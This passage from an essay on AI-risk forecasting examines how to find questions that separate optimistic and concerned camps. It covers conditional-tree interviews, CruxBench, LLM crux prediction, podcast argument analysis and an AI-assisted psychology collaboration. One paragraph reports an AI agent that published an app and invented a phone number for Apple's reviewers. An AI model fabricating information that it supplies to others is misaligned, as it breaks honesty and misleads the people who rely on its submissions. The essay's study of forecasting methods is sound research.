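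The experiment belongs to a programme called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues introduced it in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* as a group of 17 researchers with a range of expectations about AI. It aims to test AI on long, messy tasks and give early warning of new abilities, which should interest both sides. But Kapoor and Narayanan help to run it, and nobody who wrote AI 2027 is a member. The two sides did not agree beforehand on what an accepted or rejected paper would mean, so the experiment was not an adversarial collaboration, though Kirgis and colleagues invite such collaborations for follow-up studies.

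CRUX's first experiment is closer to Narayanan's test of a reliable but expensive agent. An AI agent built a simple breathing-exercise app and got it into Apple's App Store for about $1,000, most of which it spent checking whether Apple had approved the app. It needed human help once, when it could not find its login details, and it invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The agent was clearly capable, but making up the phone number means it was not yet as reliable as the agent Narayanan had in mind.

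### Is there an early test?

The two sides agree about broad outcomes before strong AGI but disagree about how AI gains new abilities, so they could make different forecasts about experiments on that process. Christiano's point to Yudkowsky would rule out an early test only if the two sides agreed about everything before strong AGI.

Repeating the research test each year would be one such experiment. The first results fit both views. The agents' poor judgement is consistent with AI as Normal Technology, and their better engineering is consistent with AI 2027, which had not predicted that AI would be good at every part of research by then. Later results should be more informative. Neither side has published a forecast, but suppose, for illustration, that one gives a 60% chance that AI papers will regularly satisfy the original authors by the end of 2028, and the other gives 20%. The result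 would favour the first side by 3 to 1 if this happens, and the second by 2 to 1 if it doesn't.

Evidence that AI does excellent research might not change Narayanan's mind much, because he could still expect the rest of the world to adopt it slowly. But he has said that evidence of AI companies handing broad responsibility to their own systems would substantially change his views. The companies hold most of that evidence, and outsiders see only what they choose to share. Cotra and Narayanan both supported rules that would make companies more open about it.

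A reader of the joint essay described another case that the two sides could try to settle now. The reader asked whether AI 2027 would predict a rapid takeoff if AI did 60–70% of the tasks in AI research, mostly engineering, while people still supplied the new ideas. Results from METR and from Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI research may already be moving towards a similar division of work. If AI 2027 holds that automating the engineering is enough for a rapid takeoff, it should predict that progress will keep accelerating even while agents fail at open-ended research. If it holds that AI must also supply the ideas, several more years of such failures should push its forecast of takeoff later.

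## Can better methods find more discriminating questions?

Participants in the 2023 study found their questions mostly by talking to someone who disagreed with them, and even the best of these questions should narrow the disagreement only slightly. Better ones may exist, and researchers have since looked for them by interviewing experts one at a time, asking language models, and searching transcripts of the two sides' public remarks.

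A question can have a high value of information (VOI) for one person without a high value of discrimination (VOD) between two. Most newer methods measure only VOI or measure neither.

### From an interview to a forecasting question

The Forecasting Research Institute calls its method "conditional trees". *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and related risks. Each interview lasted about an hour and began with the person's forecast of whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

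The interviewer then asked for an event by 2030 that would make extinction seem more likely. The expert thought of several, chose one, described it in detail, and said what their forecast would become if it happened. Next they imagined that it had happened and looked for another such event by 2050, and then another by 2070. Experts who expected powerful AI sooner could choose earlier dates. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance, given the ones before it, so the experts could not simply describe the most frightening thing they could imagine.

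The result is a tree in which each event either happens or doesn't, and each branch ends in a new forecast of extinction. Most interviews followed one path towards catastrophe. A few focused on reassuring signs instead, for example when the expert already thought extinction very likely.

A separate team wrote the final questions, so the experts did not have to. The team drafted several versions of each question, considered how it could come out as a yes or a no for the wrong reason, and moved thresholds that made the answer too predictable. This produced 75 questions. The institute offered $1,000 to interviewees whose ideas led to the most valuable ones.

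Eight skeptical superforecasters, all participants in the 2023 study, spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. McCaslin and colleagues put 13 of the questions into longer surveys, where the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each. Eleven concerned experts also answered, but most had little time, so each saw only three or six questions.

### One branch of a tree

One expert worried about a "warning shot" in which AI shuts many people out of an important part of life, perhaps by blacklisting them, and the authorities respond badly. This worry became a question about 2030, and the answer is yes if AI systems in any country do at least one of several things, such as keeping 1% of the population from their money for a year or stopping 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

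This was the most informative question about 2030 for both groups. Its VOI was 1.26% of the maximum for the average expert and 3.55% for the average superforecaster. On average, the experts gave a yes a 37% chance and the superforecasters gave it 16%. A yes would favour the experts' view by about 2.3 to 1, and a no would favour the superforecasters' by about 1.3 to 1.

But the superforecasters' score depends almost entirely on one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance and said it would raise their forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Futures where the event happens therefore contributed 0.05% (0.5% times 10%), half of this person's total risk. The question scored 25% of the maximum for this person but averaged about 0.5% for the other seven, which would have put it behind four other questions about 2030.

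It probably wouldn't bring the two groups' forecasts closer together either. A yes would nearly double the experts' average forecast, from about 17% to about 32%. The average for the other seven superforecasters would stay the same, so bad news would widen the gap, as it would on the autonomous replication question.

### Did the interviews beat the public platforms?

McCaslin and colleagues compared their questions with ten popular questions about AI from Metaculus and Manifold. The popular ones included whether AI would pass a particular Turing test, make films, or beat people at football using robots. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher with the superforecasters than all ten popular ones. Among questions about 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative, and chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 2.5% of the time. For later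 dates they were 11 times as informative, but that result was not statistically significant.

Without the one unusual superforecaster's answer, the interview questions about 2030 would still be about six times as informative as the popular ones.

A more serious problem is how the two sets were chosen. Most of the interview questions had passed a screening for informativeness, done partly by the same superforecasters who later rated them. The popular questions had been selected only for the attention they drew, and the people who wrote them were not trying to predict extinction. McCaslin and colleagues did include two interview questions picked at random from the bottom half of the screening. These scored 0.02% and 0.26%, about the same as the popular ones. So the screening may have contributed as much as the interviews to the interview questions' higher scores, and a fairer test would have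 screened a few hundred platform questions in the same way.

The screening worked badly for the experts, on whose behalf five people who knew their views well had rated the questions. One of the two questions from the bottom half asks whether AI will buy more than $1 million of goods and services a year without human direction. The experts themselves ranked it second among the questions about 2030. The stand-ins could not reliably guess what would change the experts' minds, which is a reason to ask the opponents directly.

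McCaslin and colleagues found much the same division as in the 2023 study. For the experts, the most informative question was whether there would still be no AI by 2070 that is both generally capable and safely aligned with human values. It scored 14.71% of the maximum for the experts and 0.37% for the superforecasters. Each question had only four to eight answers, and no difference between any two questions was statistically significant, so the rankings are only suggestive.

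The method also takes a lot of work. Producing the 75 questions took more than 20 interviews and a team of writers, and the experts were much less willing to rate questions than to suggest them. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened ten of the questions to public forecasting.

### Can language models propose the questions?

A language model can suggest a hundred cruxes in a few minutes, but someone still has to find out whether they are any good. *CruxBench* tested them against market prices. Eight language models were given recent news about each of 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and each model proposed a yes-or-no question that should have an answer within the next 30 days. Another model then searched the news for the moment when the answer became known. A crux scored well if the average Polymarket price in the 24 hours after that moment was very different from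 the average in the 24 hours before it.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits of information per crux. Picking a moment at random would have scored 0.007, because prices move anyway, and picking the largest move with hindsight would have scored 0.129. Only three of the eight models clearly beat the random choice. The researchers could not test the newest models because their training data might have included the outcomes.

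Small differences in wording changed questions' scores a great deal. After the theft of jewels from the Louvre, traders in one market bet on whether any of them would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 generated a question about whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect. DeepSeek's model generated almost the same question but required the suspect to be charged as well. The market price moved when police arrested two people, which gave Claude's question a score of 0.135 bits. Traders learned little more when prosecutors brought charges four days later, so DeepSeek's question scored 0.002 bits.

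This is a tougher test than asking people what they would think after an imagined event, because it uses real changes. But it is hard to apply to AI catastrophe, because nobody could collect on a correct bet on extinction. Other news may also move a price on the same day. A price combines everyone's views into one number, so a change in it does not show whether opposing camps have moved closer.

A language model asked for the same forecast several times will reason somewhat differently each time. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can predict which factual questions its answers will differ on across those attempts. The test used 59 college basketball games and 15 events from Metaculus, such as whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy.

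Reber and colleagues obtained cruxes in three ways: they asked a model for them before it made any forecasts, read them off a single finished forecast, and compared many finished forecasts two at a time. For the basketball games, the model asked for cruxes in advance had read the same scouting reports that the forecasts used. Another model grouped cruxes that the same evidence would settle. They then counted how many groups contained cruxes from both the advance list and the list based on many forecasts.

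In basketball, the two lists overlapped in only 13% of the groups. Shuffling the same cruxes at random between the lists would have given 39%, which suggests that the model was naming different kinds of question rather than just being imprecise. Before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, for instance, it suggested that free throws might decide the result, but one thing its forecasts differed on was how many turnovers Iowa State had forced against an earlier opponent. For the Metaculus events, the overlap was 40%, compared with 71% for a random shuffle.

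Reber and colleagues tried five prompt wordings for basketball and 11 for Metaculus, but changing the prompt did not help much. Asking for more specific cruxes left the overlap in basketball at about 17%. Reading one finished forecast came closer, with an overlap of 19% against 25% for a random shuffle, but still missed most of the cruxes that appeared across all the forecasts.

The forecasts came mostly from small, cheap models, and for Metaculus the model predicting the cruxes was not given the web pages that the forecasts relied on. The test counted every crux equally, so the results do not show whether the missed cruxes would have changed the forecast much. The test also did not measure whether any model's forecast changed when it was given an answer.

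Still, researchers gave the participants in the 2023 study a similar task when they asked them to name in advance what would change their minds. If people are as bad at this as the models were, it might be better to collect many written forecasts from each camp and look for the facts on which they differ. This is a guess, because people may be better at identifying their own reasons than a small language model is.

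### Finding a premise and finding a test

Both camps have already explained their reasons at length in public. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026. They extracted and summarized what each guest had said about the effects of AI. Two models then independently broke every argument into a conclusion and its premises, and a third combined their answers. The models sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal claims and value judgements. They also added premises that speakers seemed to assume but didn't state.

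Next, the models compared pairs of arguments about existential risk, one from an optimist and one from a pessimist. They found 7,526 pairs with incompatible conclusions and looked for the premises on which each pair conflicted. A disagreement counted as a "root" if it would remain even if the others were settled.

In the average pair, claims about cause and effect made up 40% of the roots but only 29% of the premises, and forecasts made up 26% of the roots but only 11% of the premises. Current facts made up only 19% of the roots but 39% of the premises, and values were also less common among the roots. So the guests mostly agreed about what AI is like now and what would be bad, but disagreed about how it will develop. Koçak and colleagues summarize the dispute as "emergence versus design". Pessimists think AI will develop abilities and failures its makers cannot foresee, while optimists think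 its makers can design it to be safe and correct it gradually.

Two people checked a sample of 200 of the extracted arguments, and neither had reservations about 196 of them. However, the guests on one podcast may not represent either camp, and a guest who gave several arguments counts several times. The people in most pairs never had a chance to answer each other.

Finding a premise like this is useful, but it doesn't provide an observation that would test it. One pair is Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligent AI for ever. The models traced part of their disagreement to whether AI's abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. To test this, LeCun and Yampolskiy would need to find a measurable event with a set date and give it different probabilities.

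Suppose someone asked whether developers will fix most newly discovered security failures in AI systems within three months, every year until 2030. LeCun would presumably expect them to. Yampolskiy could expect the same, because he claims that safety measures would have to work without a single failure for a hundred years or more, and a few good years would not contradict that. Yudkowsky and Christiano had the same difficulty. They knew almost exactly which premise divided them, but still spent months looking for a forecast on which they disagreed.

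The analysis also does not measure how much a conclusion depends on each premise. LeCun has three separate arguments for his conclusion, so an observation that refuted one of them might hardly change his mind. A root disagreement is one that does not depend on the other disagreements, but it may still matter little to either person's forecast.

Koçak and colleagues want to help observers and policymakers understand the dispute without having to bring the two sides together, and they do not claim to reconcile the opponents. It matters less for that purpose whether LeCun or Yampolskiy would accept the machine's account of their disagreement, but it would matter a great deal for a test that both sides had to agree on.

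### An AI-assisted collaboration in psychology

In a 2026 psychology study, opponents used AI to design a test that they then carried out (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*). People tend to overestimate the percentage of faces in a display that belong to an ethnic minority. The opponents disagreed about whether people overestimate even more when that group is also a minority in their own community.

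Language models extracted and organized each camp's claims, helped to identify the main points of disagreement, and drafted experiments. The researchers refined these drafts into two experiments and registered their plans in advance. The experiments varied both the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnicity of the participants' communities. People overestimated more when the minority in the display was also a minority where they lived. After seeing the results, the two camps' levels of confidence in the main hypotheses moved closer together.

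That is a better outcome than most of the adversarial collaborations described earlier, but it may owe little to the AI. Mellers and colleagues point out that the collaboration was not compared with a similar one without AI. They suggest that an AI can make the process seem fairer by acting as an impartial observer. The opponents were also able to run their experiment in full, which may have helped. Nobody can do that yet in the dispute over AI risk. A language model could help word and organize the arguments in that dispute, but it could not supply the missing evidence.

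### How the methods compare

| Method | Does it generate questions? | Does it measure how well they separate two views? | Do the opponents endorse them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 study of AI risk | Yes, mostly in conversations between opponents | Yes, with VOD | Partly; both sides helped to write and rate them, but valued different ones |
| McCaslin and colleagues | Yes, in interviews | Mostly VOI; they used VOD only in screening, with stand-ins for the experts | Partly; each side rated them separately |
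| *CruxBench* | Yes, with language models | No; it measures changes in a market price | Nobody asked opponents |
| Reber and colleagues | Yes, from differences between a model's forecasts | No; it shows only where the forecasts differ | There were no human opponents |
| Koçak and colleagues | No, it finds premises | No | Nobody asked the speakers |
| Mellers and colleagues (psychology) | Yes, as draft experiments | They compared the camps' confidence after the results | Yes, after revising the drafts |

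The faster methods are best at producing candidate questions. They cannot replace the slow step, in which people from both camps say how likely an event is and what they would think if it happened. McCaslin and colleagues found that this is the step busy experts are least willing to do.

### Asking about several events together

All of these methods consider questions mainly one at a time, and so may miss events that separate two views only in combination.

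Suppose a concerned forecaster and a skeptic both give a 30% chance to a costly AI disaster by 2030, and both give a 50% chance to governments tightening the rules on AI. Neither question alone can discriminate between them. But the skeptic expects governments to respond to a disaster, and the concerned forecaster doubts it:

| What happens by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptic | Which view it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
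| Disaster, no tighter rules | 20% | 2% | Concerned, 10 to 1 |
| Disaster and tighter rules | 10% | 28% | Skeptic, 2.8 to 1 |
| Tighter rules, no disaster | 40% | 22% | Concerned, 1.8 to 1 |
| Neither | 30% | 48% | Skeptic, 1.6 to 1 |

Together the two questions test whether people will notice trouble and deal with it, which is one of the things the camps disagree about. If the answers would also change the forecasters' estimates of catastrophe, the two answers together could bring those estimates closer, though neither could alone.

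Some of the best interview questions already combine events in this way. The superforecasters' highest-scoring question, at 6.34%, was whether by 2050 AI would kill more than a million people without anyone intending it, and experts would then judge that the world's response had not noticeably reduced the danger. That score too depended heavily on one person. But a no to this combined question could mean either that there was no disaster or that there was one and the response reduced the danger, and these two outcomes should affect a forecast very differently.

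McCaslin and colleagues went further with seven of the superforecasters, asking them about combinations of answers to four questions. For each of the 16 possible combinations, the superforecasters estimated its probability and the risk of extinction that would follow from it. The spreadsheet showed each person the overall forecast their answers implied, so they could spot contradictions. The group's average estimate of extinction risk would rise from 0.94% to about 10% if all four alarming events happened, and fall to about 0.3% if none did. These skeptics could therefore imagine evidence that would bring them close to the concerned camp, although they thought most of it unlikely.

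Their average starting forecast had risen since the main survey, when it was 0.25%. Much of the increase came from one person, who went from 1% to 4.2%. Another went from 0.1% to 0.4%. They may have been reacting to several months of news, or the exercise may have made them notice risks they had overlooked. If the exercise caused the increase, their earlier answers about single questions were less reliable than they looked.

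The concerned experts did not take part because the task was too much work, so nobody can yet calculate how far these combinations would bring the two camps together. Combining four questions requires 32 numbers from each person, while combining two would require eight, about as many as an expert gave when answering a few questions separately. Choosing the questions is harder, because only three of the 13 in the main survey ranked in the top half for both groups, and only one of those, on AI shutting people out of money or elections, will have an answer by 2030.
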